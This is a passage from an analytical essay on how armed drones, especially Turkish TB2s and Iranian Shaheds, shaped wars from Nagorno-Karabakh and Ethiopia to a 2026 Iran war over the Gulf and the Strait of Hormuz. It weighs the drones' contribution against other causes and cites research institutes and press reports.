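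Most of Armenia's air defences dated from the Soviet era, and their crews could not combine data from different radars. Hecht concludes that only one type, the Tor, could threaten the TB2 and the Israeli one-way drones, and that Armenia apparently had just six. Armenia had also been overconfident. After a short clash in July 2020, an Armenian general said that his forces had shot down more than a dozen Israeli-made drones in a few days. Before the war began in September, Azerbaijan added the TB2, which could fire from up to 8 km away and so did not have to fly within range of the guns that had worked in July.

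Hecht estimated how much Armenian equipment the drones destroyed from photographs and videos collected by the research group Oryx. The images show 563 drone kills, about 13 a day. That is 75% of the destruction in the images but only about 45% of the total that Azerbaijan's president claimed. The true share probably lies between these figures. The images exaggerate the drones' part in the damage because drones, unlike howitzers, record their own strikes. Most of the images come from the cameras of Turkish TB2s, but some of those show strikes by one-way drones that the TB2 only filmed, so the TB2's own share is even less certain.

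Azerbaijan mostly used its drones to destroy the guns, reserves and supplies behind the front. Artillery made up 38% of the proven drone kills, trucks 28%, and tanks and other armoured vehicles 22%. Azerbaijan's infantry still had to fight for the ground, as the country's losses show. It admitted at least 2,900 deaths, compared with nearly 4,000 Armenians dead or missing.

The battle for the city of Shusha (Shushi in Armenian) illustrates this division of labour. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach it, then fought some 2,000 Armenians in the streets. Fog kept the drones from attacking Armenian tanks, so the Azerbaijanis relied on portable anti-tank weapons, rockets and artillery. Armenia accepted defeat once the city fell. But over the previous six weeks, the drones had destroyed guns and trucks that the defenders needed.

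*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, the 2022 article by Calcara and colleagues, emphasises that Azerbaijan was already the stronger side. Hecht describes the armies on the ground as equals in equipment and determination. The disagreement matters for the removal test, because a much stronger Azerbaijan might still have won without drones, only more slowly, whereas an evenly matched one probably would not have won at all. Hecht has the better case, since Azerbaijan had outspent Armenia for years without regaining the territory, and part of that money had gone into the drones. Early ground attacks also failed to break through. Hecht concludes that Azerbaijan could not have achieved the same success without drones, but that drones did not win the war alone.

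Hecht argues that an air force like America's or Israel's would have done at least as well in place of the drones. Azerbaijan could not afford one, and for the same money drones were almost certainly the better purchase. Its own pilots flew about 600 missions, mostly in Su-25 attack jets and helicopters, and could fly more freely as Armenia lost its air defences. This war is the clearest success for Turkish drones in a conflict between two armies.

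Azerbaijan used TB2s again in September 2023, when it took the rest of the region in about a day. By then it had blockaded the Armenian population for nine months, and the defenders could hardly have held out even if Azerbaijan had not used drones.

### Why sceptics and supporters disagree

Calcara and colleagues concluded from these wars that drones did not give attackers an advantage against capable air defences, did not strengthen the weaker side, and did not make close combat or military skill less important. All three findings fit the hider-finder theory.

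The evidence for the first conclusion is partly how many drones each side lost, but losses are a poor guide to who won.

| War | Drones of Turkey or its ally | Losses | Opposing air defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Libya | 24, mostly TB2s | 22 | Pantsirs | Haftar's army left the west |
| Idlib | About 20 TB2s and Ankas | 10 reported | Russian-made short-range systems | Ceasefire; Syrian army kept most gains |
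| Nagorno-Karabakh | TB2s (number unknown) and about 230 Israeli one-way drones | 2 documented TB2s | Mostly Soviet-era missiles; 6 Tors | Azerbaijan regained most of the territory |

The side with the heaviest losses in the table won its war. A state that makes its own drones can bear such losses more easily than one that buys them.

The second conclusion is stronger, but it does not refute the claim about middle powers. Calcara and colleagues asked whether drones help the weak beat the strong, and Turkey was stronger than Haftar's army, the Syrian army or Armenia. Turkey already has the equipment and officers that such drones need, so the drones increase its lead over weaker neighbours. Drones can therefore add to a middle power's influence in its region even if they do not help the weak beat the strong.

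Some writers gave the drones more credit. In *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*, published in December 2020 and reprinted by Al Majalla, the political scientist Jason Lyall says that armed drones played "a dominant, perhaps decisive, role" in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine (referring to the fighting before 2022). The Armenian magazine EVN Report argues that many accounts of Armenia's 2020 defeat overemphasise drones, but also warns against underestimating them.

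*The drone revolution?*, by James Patton Rogers and James Wesley Hutto, gives a more careful reply. They accept that drones are unlikely to decide a war between two industrialised armies, because both sides have so many other weapons that no single one matters much. In a civil war, or a foreign intervention with limited aims, drones can tip the result because there are fewer weapons on the battlefield. Their examples are Ukraine, where drones did not decide the war, and Ethiopia, where they say drones did.

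### Ukraine before and after Russia organised its defences

Ukraine had been buying TB2s since 2019. When Russian columns drove towards Kyiv in February 2022, their air defences and jamming were poorly organised, and the TB2s destroyed vehicles along the roads. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a report by the Washington research institute CNAS, credits the TB2s with stopping the advance. Rogers and Hutto put more weight on Russia's failure to quickly capture Hostomel airport, which its northern force needed for supplies, and on its troops having expected little resistance.

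Kyiv would therefore probably have survived without the TB2. Ukraine also released videos of the drones' strikes when morale was low, which may have encouraged people at home and governments abroad to believe that Ukraine could fight on. This benefit is easy to overlook when applying the removal test.

The TB2's decline in Ukraine after Russia organised its air defences is a useful comparison, because the drone and the enemy army stayed the same while the defences improved. The hardest test would be a war between a drone state and a great power that is ready from the first day. In Ukraine, Russia's air defences were disorganised for only the first few weeks.

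CNAS adds that drones in Ukraine were most valuable for finding artillery targets, and that neither side gained a decisive edge because each copied the other's innovations. Its study covers the war up to August 2023, before FPV drones took over much of the artillery's work, but the point about copying still holds.

### Ethiopia's recovery in 2021

Ethiopia's war is the strongest evidence that the drones can affect who wins. It broke out in November 2020 between the federal government and forces from Tigray, a northern region. By late 2021 the Tigrayans had advanced to within about 85 miles (140 km) of the capital, Addis Ababa, and France and Britain told their citizens to leave. The government obtained TB2s from Turkey, Wing Loong IIs from the UAE and Mohajer-6s from Iran. Only one paved road ran south from Tigray, and about a dozen drones at a time patrolled it and fired at trucks. The Tigrayans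 ran short of supplies, retreated about 270 miles (435 km) and asked for a ceasefire, and their leaders blamed the drones.

Other things changed at the same time. The government had recruited huge numbers of volunteers and started a counteroffensive in October. Regional militias and Eritrea, Ethiopia's northern neighbour, were also attacking the Tigrayans. The Tigrayans may also have run out of strength after advancing so far. Rogers and Hutto rejected this last explanation because the Tigrayans were still moving forward on several fronts until the drones cut their supply lines. They admit their evidence is preliminary, but a long column on a single road is the kind of target a patrolling drone can stop.

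The government's crewed aircraft provide a rough test of whether something else could have done the drones' work. Brendon Cannon and Ash Rossiter have argued that Su-25 and MiG-23 jets did much of the bombing. Rogers and Hutto found little sign of this and note that the Tigrayans had shot down at least four aircraft, which may have made the air force cautious. In any case, the jets had failed to stop the advance before the drones arrived. Cannon, in *Game-Changing Drones*, a chapter comparing Libya, Yemen, Ethiopia and Ukraine, emphasises how much drone users depended on outside support.

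The drones probably saved the Ethiopian government, but they did not win the war. ECFR's *Deadly skies* (2025), a policy brief from a European research institute, notes that the government still had to accept mediated peace talks. Fighting in Tigray continued until November 2022. NANHRI, a network of African human rights institutions, cites an estimate of 600,000 deaths from all causes in the war.

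Ethiopia also complicates the claim that drones give power to the state that makes them. If Turkey had refused to sell the TB2, the government would still have had Emirati-supplied and Iranian drones over the same road. Drones as a class pass the removal test here, but the TB2 on its own might not. A supplier that a customer can replace has less power over the result, however good its drone is. IPSS (2026), published by an institute in Addis Ababa, describes how the case made scholars reconsider their scepticism about drones, but says much less about Turkey's influence.

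### Pakistan and India, May 2025

Pakistan's four-day conflict with India is a weak test of Turkish drones. India's military said on 9 May 2025 that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places the night before. It said the wreckage appeared to be from the Songar, a small armed drone made by the Turkish company Asisguard. Indian briefers suggested that Pakistan wanted to test India's air defences and collect intelligence. They said guns and jamming had brought down many of the drones. Pakistan denied some of the attacks India reported.

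Even if India's account is right, removing the drones would have changed little. The conflict was shaped by an air battle, in which Pakistan used Chinese-made fighters and missiles to shoot down Indian jets, and by India's missile strikes on Pakistani air bases. A ceasefire followed on 10 May. The Songar is much smaller than a TB2 and flies only short distances, so its losses are not evidence about armed surveillance drones. Pakistan owns TB2s and Akıncıs, but there is little sign that they played a large part against India's modern air defences.

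The drones may also have been useful for drawing a response from Indian air defences. Azerbaijan's An-2s were valuable because the enemy tracked them and fired at them. If the Songars made Indian crews switch on their radars, Pakistan may have learned something useful for a future war, but neither government has published evidence that would confirm this or rule it out.

### When both sides have drones: Sudan

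Sudan's civil war began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. At first only the army had an air force. According to Schwartz and his co-authors, Iran gave the army Mohajer-6 drones and Egypt sent it Turkish TB2s, while the UAE supplied the RSF with Chinese Wing Loong IIs and FH-95s. Both sides could then launch air strikes with drones of a similar class.

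Adding equal drone forces to both sides should shift the balance toward the weaker one. If one side starts with three units of strength and the other with one, and each adds two units in drones, the ratio falls from 3:1 to 5:3, or about 1.7:1. The weaker side gains more in relative terms because it started with less. In Sudan, the RSF had no air power before it acquired drones, so drones ended the army's monopoly in the air rather than restoring the position of 2023.

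Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones also prolong such wars. Drones make the fight more even, so it takes longer to settle, and they make it hard to gather troops for a surprise attack. They also let foreign governments intervene more cheaply and without risking their own soldiers, and wars with foreign sponsors tend to last longer. Schwartz and colleagues write that drones have "arguably" lengthened the war in Sudan. They are right to be cautious, because the army had failed to defeat the RSF even when it had the only air force. With the same foreign money, rifles and fighters, the war might have lasted as long without drones.

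Drones did not freeze the front in Sudan either. The army recaptured Khartoum in March 2025, and the RSF took El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in the western region of Darfur, that October after a siege of more than a year. The front moved even faster in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where both sides also used armed drones. In January 2024 a Congolese drone strike killed the intelligence chief of M23, a rebel group that Rwanda supports. A year later M23 took the city of Goma with help from Rwandan troops and drone strikes, probably by Turkish-made aircraft. M23's earlier rebellion, in 2012 and 2013, had no air support and failed, but Rwanda's soldiers were at least as important to the later victory as its drones.

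The war in Libya suggests how such a balance can break. Both sides had armed drones in 2019, and they reached a stalemate. The stalemate ended when Turkey gave one side air defences and jammers, and returned when Russia sent jets to the other. If this pattern is general, a foreign backer that supplies something other than drones influences the result more than one that only matches the other side's drones.

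### Opponent, terrain and ally

Drones like the TB2 have been most effective against opponents who moved vehicles along roads and had few air defences that could detect a small, slow aircraft. Insurgents with no air defences are the easiest opponents. *The Proliferation of Combat Drones in Civil and Interstate Conflicts*, an article on Turkey and Azerbaijan, reports that the number of fighters from the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, killed for each member of the Turkish security forces killed rose fourfold after Turkey introduced armed drones. Ground operations and artillery also contributed, but drones made hit-and-run attacks much harder because they could follow the attackers home.

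How quickly the opponent adapts also matters. Syrian troops recovered within days and Russia's army within weeks or months. Armenia deployed better air defences and jammers, and in May 2020 Haftar's Pantsir crews learned to hide from Turkish jamming by switching off their radars, but both changes came too late. A drone force therefore needs soldiers who can take ground before the enemy adjusts, which Azerbaijan had and the rebels in Idlib lacked.

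Drones work better where their flights are short and the enemy has few supply routes. No part of Nagorno-Karabakh is more than about 70 km from Azerbaijani territory, and its mountains hid approaching aircraft from radar and forced Armenian supplies onto a few roads. Ethiopia's drones had one paved road to watch. Forest, fog and cities remove much of this advantage, so Azerbaijan's soldiers had to capture Shusha on foot.

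The most useful ally provides air defences, jammers, planners and replacement aircraft along with the drones. Turkey did this in Libya and, to a large extent, for Azerbaijan. Without that help, a buyer can expect gains mainly against insurgents or a badly equipped army. Azerbaijan also benefited because Russia, which had a base in Armenia, mostly limited itself to jamming and then brokered the ceasefire. If Russia had sent Armenia modern air defences with trained crews in the first week, the TB2s over Nagorno-Karabakh might have done no better than the first ones did over Tripoli.

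## Iran's drone campaigns against Israel and the Gulf

Turkish drones mostly helped armies take or hold ground, while Iran has used its one-way drones mainly for coercion, to make opponents change course without conquering them. Destroyed tanks and captured towns therefore don't measure their success. The fourth premise holds for these weapons only if the United States, Israel or the Gulf states acted differently because Iran had them.

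### Denial and punishment

A state can coerce by denial or by punishment. Denial makes the opponent's military plan fail, so that there is no point in continuing. Punishment hurts the opponent, often by hitting its cities and industry, until continuing costs more than the goal is worth. One condition covers both:

*an opponent gives way when: cost of continuing > chance of success × value of the goal*

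Punishment increases the harm an opponent expects to suffer, while denial lowers the opponent's chance of success. Denial is harder because it requires hitting particular targets at the right time, such as the radar that guides a raid. For punishment, almost any expensive target will do, so a Shahed's small warhead is often enough.

Punishment fails if the opponent values its goal highly enough. Israeli leaders describe a nuclear-armed Iran as a threat to their country's existence, so Iran would have to do enormous damage to change their minds. The Gulf governments had much less at stake when the 2026 war began, and Qatar was mediating between Washington and Tehran. Iran could hurt them and hope they would press the United States to stop.

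RUSI describes Iran's strategy in 2026 as mostly punishment, meant to deter further strikes and to draw attention away from its nuclear and missile programmes. The earlier campaigns were almost entirely punishment, although IISS blurs the distinction by calling them "denial-by-punishment". Iran attempted denial on a large scale only in 2026, when it also attacked the radars and aircraft that its enemies relied on.

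### Abqaiq and the Red Sea

In September 2019, drones and cheap cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil site at Khurais and the huge oil processing plant at Abqaiq. The drones included the Shahed-131, the smaller predecessor of the Shahed-136. The attack temporarily stopped about half of Saudi oil production. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but some reports traced the launch to Iraq or to Iran itself. According to IISS, this uncertainty is part of what makes such drones useful in conflicts short of open war, since a government that cannot prove who attacked it finds it harder to retaliate. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States bombed Iran in response.

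The Abqaiq attack showed that a few accurate weapons could do great damage to an economy that depends on a few large plants, but it left open whether Iran could do the same against a defender who was expecting an attack.

The Houthis' attacks on ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden lasted much longer. IISS judges them probably the most successful use of drones by Iran or its allies in the wars that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. The Houthis used drones to find ships and to hit them. Merchant vessels had no defence. Warships shot down many of the drones, but their crews had trained mainly against anti-ship cruise missiles rather than small, low-flying drones that give off little heat.

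Many shipping companies sent their vessels around southern Africa instead. Drones were only part of the reason, because the Houthis also fired missiles and hold the Red Sea coast around the Yemeni port of Hodeidah, close to the shipping route. Shipping companies are also easier to coerce than governments because they can take another route. The Houthis said they wanted to stop Israel's war in Gaza, but Israel did not give way.

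### Israel in 2024 and 2025

Iran first attacked Israel directly on 13 April 2024, after an Israeli strike on its embassy in Damascus. It launched about 170 one-way drones, 120 ballistic missiles and 30 cruise missiles. According to Israeli sources, no drone reached Israeli airspace. American, British, French, Israeli and Jordanian fighter jets shot down the drones.

Distance was one reason for the failure. A Shahed takes more than five hours to fly the 1,000 km or so from western Iran to Israel, while a ballistic missile takes about a quarter of an hour. Iran has to launch the drones hours earlier for the two to arrive together. As IISS points out, the drones gave Israel's missile defences ample warning, when they should have helped the missiles by keeping the defenders busy. When Iran attacked again in October 2024, it used only ballistic missiles.

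In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile sites, starting the Twelve-Day War. Iran launched about 1,000 drones in response, including the jet-powered Shahed-238. Israeli officials said that only one or two hit anything in Israel. By that count, at $35,000 per drone, Iran spent between $17 million and $35 million per hit, 50 to 100 times the roughly $350,000 that Russia was spending per hit with similar drones in Ukraine.

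IISS concludes that these attacks were largely unsuccessful. It attributes this to the long flight, the crewed aircraft and electronic warfare, noting that Iranian officials have repeatedly said Israel's jamming surprised them. It also thinks that results across the region depended on how much cost each defender would accept. Israel and its partners had good reason to fly jets all night for twelve days, and could afford to do so.

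Attacks by Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement allied with Iran, show the role of distance more clearly. Hezbollah launched smaller drones from just across Israel's northern border, where hills hid them and Israel had little warning. In October 2024, one hit a barracks near Binyamina, killing four soldiers and injuring 58, and another damaged Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's home. These short-range attacks produced more serious drone strikes in a single month than Iran did with 1,000 drones launched from far away. But IISS rates Hezbollah's overall military performance as limited.

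Israel used drones for denial in the same June war. Its agents inside Iran launched small one-way drones and anti-tank missiles at Iranian air defences. Israeli jets could then fly freely over Tehran, and Israeli armed surveillance drones hunted mobile missile launchers in western Iran. Israel lost at least five of these surveillance drones. The drones worked because Israel combined them with spies and a strong air force, whereas Iran had no air force that could have joined its drones over Israel.

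Iran's retaliation did not deter its enemies either. Eight months after the Twelve-Day War, Israel attacked again, and this time the United States joined from the first day.

### The first week of the 2026 war

American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. Iran began firing missiles within three hours. It targeted both Israel and the Gulf states. The Gulf states are all much closer to Iran than Israel is, and several host American bases.

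CSIS compiled the attacks that Gulf defence ministries and open sources reported from 1 to 8 March. Drones made up 71% of them, and ballistic and cruise missiles made up the rest. The CSIS percentages imply a total of about 3,030 attacks, some 2,150 of them by drone.

| Country | Drones as a share of attacks | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 85% (1,422 drones, 246 missiles) | Commercial centres, transport, military sites |
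| Saudi Arabia | about 85% | Ras Tanura refinery, Prince Sultan Air Base, Riyadh |
| Bahrain | high | Headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet |
| Kuwait | about 51% | American military sites |
| Qatar | about 32% | Al Udeid Air Base, civilian aviation sites nearby |

Iran also struck ports in Oman and ships near the Strait of Hormuz. On 5 March a drone attack hit the airport in Nakhchivan, a detached part of Azerbaijan, although Azerbaijan had just sent condolences for Khamenei's death.

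The average of 71% is high largely because the UAE received two-thirds of the drones but little more than a quarter of the missiles. In the other states combined, drones made up only about 54% of the attacks. CSIS infers that Iran used drones to keep up pressure on economies, and missiles where it wanted speed or a more certain hit on a military base.

Iran relied mainly on ballistic missiles against Israel, where drones had failed twice. The Israeli military estimated that Iran fired about 170 on the first day. On 1 March a ballistic missile hit the town of Beit Shemesh and killed nine people.

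Launch counts also exaggerate drones' share of the firepower, because missiles carry more explosive and are much harder to stop. On the rough assumption that each drone carried 50 kg of explosive and the average missile 500 kg, drones carried about a fifth of the explosive that Iran launched at the Gulf in those eight days.

The attack was heaviest at the start. CSIS counted 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, two-fifths of the total for the whole period. The 1 March count may include some launches from the previous day, when the war began. From 2 March the daily number stayed between 190 and 392. CSIS interprets this as a plan to saturate the defences with one large wave, then continue at a pace that Iran could sustain. But bombing probably also reduced what Iran could launch.

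Launches fell further after that. The UAE detected about 178 drones a day up to 8 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April it had intercepted 2,256, according to Emirati figures published by the Elrom Center. If the UAE intercepted most of the drones it detected, the average for the remaining month was nearer 30 a day. Iran could keep attacking, but not on the scale of the first week.

### Damage and American losses

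Some of the most visible damage was to Dubai's image of safety, on which its economy depends. On the first day a drone, probably a Shahed-136, narrowly missed the world's tallest building, and a jet-powered Shahed-238 hit a luxury hotel. Saudi Arabia closed a refinery after a drone attack. An Amazon data centre in the UAE lost power after objects hit it and started a fire.

Successful interceptions also caused harm. Falling interceptor debris killed the first person to die in the UAE, and drone fragments started a fire at another famous Dubai hotel. The 92% interception rate reported for the UAE in the first days therefore understates the harm to cities. If that rate held until 8 March, more than 110 drones got through the UAE's defences, and many of the 1,300 it intercepted came down in the country.

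On 1 March, a one-way drone, very likely a Shahed-136, hit a tactical operations centre in Kuwait. According to RUSI, it killed more American service personnel than any previous attack in the war. A small quadcopter is suspected of scouting the site beforehand. Iranian-backed militias used the same method in Baghdad later that month, finding the target with a small drone and hitting it with a larger one.

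Iran also tried to reduce its opponents' radar coverage, hitting at least twelve American and allied ground radars with missiles and one-way drones. The United States partly made up for the loss with the E-3 Sentry, a large aircraft that carries a radar and directs other planes. On 27 March Iran destroyed an E-3 worth about $280 million with at least one missile and several drones, using satellite images that Russia and China had reportedly supplied. RUSI regards these strikes as a counter-air campaign, an attempt to weaken the enemy's air power.

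This was denial, and it had some success. With fewer radars, the Gulf's defenders got later warnings, so more drones and missiles could get through. But it did not stop the bombing of Iran, which could not keep enemy aircraft out of its own airspace. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, according to Boot's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute.

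The United States also lost 24 Reapers by 10 April and a Triton, a naval surveillance drone worth $238 million, on 9 April. Iranian air defences probably caused most of these losses, since a Shahed cannot chase another aircraft. The losses are sometimes cited as successes for Iran's cheap drones, but they are better evidence that expensive surveillance drones are vulnerable, as the TB2 was in Ukraine.

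Boot adds that the United States and its partners fired more than 1,700 Patriots in the first 16 days, nearly three times as many as the factory made in 2025, though many of them were fired at Iran's ballistic missiles.

### The Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and before the war about a fifth of the world's oil passed through it. It is less than 40 km wide at its narrowest, and Iran holds the northern shore. On 1 March attackers hit two tankers off Oman, killing a crew member, and about 150 ships stopped rather than enter the strait. Iran moved to close it the next day. It later demanded sovereignty over the strait as a condition for ending its attacks. The International Energy Agency called the resulting supply disruption the largest in the history of the oil market.

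A strait can close without a physical barrier, because shipowners and insurers keep ships away once they think a hit is likely enough. After one tanker burns, dozens of others may wait. This favours the attacker, which needs only an occasional hit and a believable threat of more.

RUSI gives drones much of the credit. Iran can launch them from small trucks, which are hard to find, against ships that try to pass and vessels clearing mines. Aircraft can bomb a fixed missile site, but stopping a truck that leaves a shed, launches a drone and drives away is much harder. In March the United States dropped 5,000-pound bombs on Iranian anti-ship missile sites along the coast and sank 16 minelayers, but shipping did not return to normal.

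A basic Shahed is a poor weapon against a moving ship because it cannot change its target in flight. A tanker sailing at 22 km/h moves 11 km in the half hour a drone might take to arrive. A basic Shahed can hit a port or an anchored ship, but hitting a moving one requires an operator with a camera, a sensor that finds ships, or a different weapon. Iran also had cruise missiles, mines and armed boats. Reports of individual attacks often describe the weapon only as a "projectile", so nobody outside the Iranian military can say what share of the hits came from drones.

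Escorts have since reopened part of the route. The first American escort operation, in early May, lasted a day, during which American forces sank seven Iranian boats and a French container ship was hit. In October US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it had helped more than 1.5 billion barrels of crude through the strait since June. That is between 10 and 12 million barrels a day, compared with about 20 million barrels a day of crude and refined fuels together before the war.

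### From the April ceasefire to December

On 8 April, after 39 days of war, the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire mediated by Pakistan. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. It also extended the ceasefire indefinitely without Iran's agreement. The two countries later reached an interim deal, the Islamabad Memorandum, and the first blockade ended on 18 June.

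Drones let Iran keep up pressure during the ceasefire. According to RUSI, drone attacks continued until 22 April at a much higher rate than missile attacks, and Iran struck the UAE with both drones and missiles on 4 and 10 May. Vasundharadevi wrote in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News (*Kuwait engages 24 Iranian drones in latest attack*) that Kuwait's air defences engaged 24 drones in one night in June and reported no casualties. Attacks this small are unlikely to break a ceasefire, but they remind shippers and investors that the war could resume.

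Full-scale fighting resumed on 8 July, and the United States reimposed its blockade six days later. By the third week of July, Iran had attacked Bahrain every day for nearly two weeks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Bahrain Says Intercepted Iranian Air Attacks* (2026). Bahrain had counted 808 Iranian attacks before this round began, a figure its foreign minister gave the UN Security Council (Massoud, *Bahrain accuses Iran of 808 attacks*, 2026).

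Iran's allies joined in. The Houthis struck Saudi tankers in the Red Sea, according to Hilotin, Vasundharadevi and Borbon in *US-Iran war escalates as Tehran vows 'eye for an eye'*. Iraqi militias had been sending drones at Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states since the war began. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran-Backed Iraqi Militias Targeted Six Regional Countries with Drones* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia responded in late July by striking militia sites in Iraq, in coordination with US Central Command. Saudi Arabia had not retaliated after the 2019 attack on Abqaiq, but the drones had made it more willing to fight.

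Iran's fire on the Gulf states decreased in the autumn while its attacks on shipping increased. There were at least twelve attacks on tankers between 28 September and 5 October, the most in any week of the war. On 9 October a projectile hit a tanker off the UAE and caused an oil spill that covered more than 750 square kilometres. The deadliest single attack on a Gulf state in these months was a Houthi attack involving a missile, which hit the airport in Riyadh in October, killing 14 civilians and injuring more than 300.

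In mid-November, after a lull of about two months, Iran resumed strikes on Gulf territory with several small drone attacks on American radars in Bahrain. *Live updates*, by Vasundharadevi, Hilotin and Borbon, reports that over the following days Iran's army said it had targeted American equipment at a base in Kuwait, an Abu Dhabi tanker was hit in the strait, and American forces struck the nearby Iranian island of Qeshm. In late November, debris from intercepted drones killed two Italian technicians at a Kuwaiti air-defence station, and Iran denied responsibility.

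The total number of missiles and drones Iran fired at the Gulf states is uncertain. In June, the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the organisation of six Gulf monarchies, said its members had intercepted more than 7,000 (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). In November he told the United Nations that Iran had fired more than 7,000 (Kossaify, *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations*, 2026). Iran must have fired more than the Gulf states intercepted, and five months had passed, so the November figure is probably an outdated minimum. Even if Iran fired 10,000, almost a third came in the first eight days of March.

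By early December there was no settlement. Iran refused to reopen the strait until the United States met seven demands, including an end to the blockade and payment for war damage. On 2 December Donald Trump said he was no longer looking for a deal, while Iran threatened to stop Gulf oil exports altogether. Tankers were still being hit off the Emirati coast.

### How much the drones contributed

The removal test also applies to Iran. Without drones, Iran would still have fired nearly 900 missiles at the Gulf in the first eight days and would still have had mines, boats and a coast on the strait. The table gives a judgement on the main results of the war.

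| Result | Contribution of one-way drones | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption in the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Large | Short distances; economies that depend on trade, tourism and oil plants |
| Deaths and damage in Israel | Small | Ballistic missiles |
| Loss of radars and the E-3 | Moderate | Missiles; satellite images |
| Closure of Hormuz | Moderate to large | Missiles, mines and boats; a narrow strait; cautious shipowners |
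| Pressure during the ceasefire | Large | Allied militias |
| Survival of the Iranian government | Small | No ground invasion; a security apparatus that held together |

Drones mattered least for the result that Iran's supporters mention most often, the survival of the Islamic Republic. It would probably have survived without Shaheds, because the United States and Israel did not send an army to Tehran and bombing alone seldom removes a government. The two countries killed Khamenei, but his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

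The drones helped Iran most by letting it keep attacking. Ballistic missiles need big launchers, which American and Israeli aircraft hunted from the first day. Boot writes that Shaheds are small, easy to hide and quick to launch, so Iran could keep firing them despite the bombing. The 2,150 or so drones that Iran launched at the Gulf in the first eight days cost about $75 million at $35,000 each. If a ballistic missile costs ten times as much as a Shahed, the same money would instead have bought about 215 more missiles, an increase of a quarter. Those missiles would have hit harder in the first week, but Iran would have had much less to fire in May.

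Iran sent much the same drones at Israel in 2025 and at the UAE in 2026, with very different results. Distance and the type of target explain more of the difference than any change in the weapon. Dubai is less than 200 km from the Iranian coast, about an hour's flight for a drone, and its hotels, ports and airports earn money only while people feel safe there. A middle power whose opponents are distant or less dependent on trade should expect results closer to those Iran got against Israel in June 2025.

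Whether drones brought about the April ceasefire is less clear. The closure of Hormuz had caused a worldwide energy crisis, which put far more pressure on Washington than damage in the Gulf did. Drones helped keep the strait closed, so they probably contributed to the American decision to stop. Mines and missiles might have kept it closed without drones, though American aircraft could have destroyed more of them if they had not also had to watch for drones.

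### Whether Iran gained or lost

Several analysts concluded in the summer that Iran had come out ahead. Lamson and Moran (2026), in *All the ways Iran beat Trump into submission*, emphasised Iran's resilience after three months of war against two of the most advanced militaries in the world. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, wrote in the American journal War on the Rocks that Iran was now "dictating the terms of the peace". Khalid (2026), in *Why the Post-War Reality Belongs to Iran*, pointed out that Iran was ordering merchant ships onto routes it had chosen and threatening force against any that strayed. No Iranian government had controlled the strait in this way before the war.

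The threat of Iranian drones has also affected American forces far beyond the Gulf. In the autumn the United States moved twelve B-1 bombers out of a base in England because it feared a drone attack ordered by Iran, and in November it moved aircraft from a second English base, though Iran had hit neither. Britain is outside the range of a Shahed, so the United States presumably feared small drones launched by agents nearby.

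Other analysts think that Iran lost more than it gained. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* recommends keeping Iran weaker than it was when the conflict began in 2023. In *David Des Roches*, Raufoglu's interview for the broadcaster RFE/RL, a retired American colonel says that Iran is losing in the long run. American and Israeli attacks have wrecked much of Iran's navy and killed many of its commanders. According to US Central Command, the blockade had stopped Iran from exporting $25 billion worth of oil by October, which made it harder for Iran to pay its allies abroad. Gulf states that had tried to stay neutral are now Iran's open enemies, and some have sought new security partners.

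The two sides disagree partly about which starting point to use. Iran in July had done remarkably well compared with the night of 28 February, when its leader was dead and its enemies controlled its airspace. But it had lost most of the regional network it had in 2023, before Israel weakened Hezbollah and Syrian rebels overthrew Assad. Drones account for some of the recovery since February but could not prevent the earlier losses, although Iran and its allies had plenty of them throughout.

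They also disagree about how long Iran's control of Hormuz will last, and events since July have supported the sceptics. The United States restored its blockade on the day Shuker and Milburn's article appeared. In late August the Israeli analyst Zimmt (2026) argued in *Iran is losing momentum, but the war is far from won* that Tehran had overestimated its gains after closing the strait and that Washington might now be making the same mistake. Iran could still attack tankers and American forces, and its nuclear capabilities remained largely intact. By late November oil was at its lowest price in three months, because rising supply outweighed the danger in the strait. A threat to the oil market weakens as buyers find other oil and escorts get more tankers through.

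In October, after 230 days of war, Froman called the American record "decidedly mixed" in *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*. Iran's record is also mixed. John Robb's claim that medium-sized powers with drones have fought superpowers to a standstill fits the negotiations better than the fighting, since American aircraft could still strike Iran whenever Washington chose. Iran's drones made the war more expensive for its neighbours and the United States and harder to end on American terms, but they did not prevent the attack in February or the second blockade in July. In early December, Iran was still under blockade and had received no payment for war damage, while the strait was still not fully open and the United States had not obtained Iran's enriched uranium.

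## What drone sales buy the seller

The fifth premise is that a drone state gains influence and new alignments by supplying drones to other governments. Influence means getting a buyer to do something it would not otherwise have done. If a government buys TB2s and then treats Turkey exactly as before, Turkey has earned money but gained no influence.

Sales bring other benefits that are easy to mistake for influence. Revenue pays for factories and new designs, and prestige makes the seller's government look capable at home and abroad. Regular contact with the buyer's officers and ministers means the seller at least gets a hearing. Governments also tend to buy weapons from states they already get on with, so good relations after a sale may predate it. Crisis Group notes that researchers have long asked whether arms exports create influence or only reflect it.

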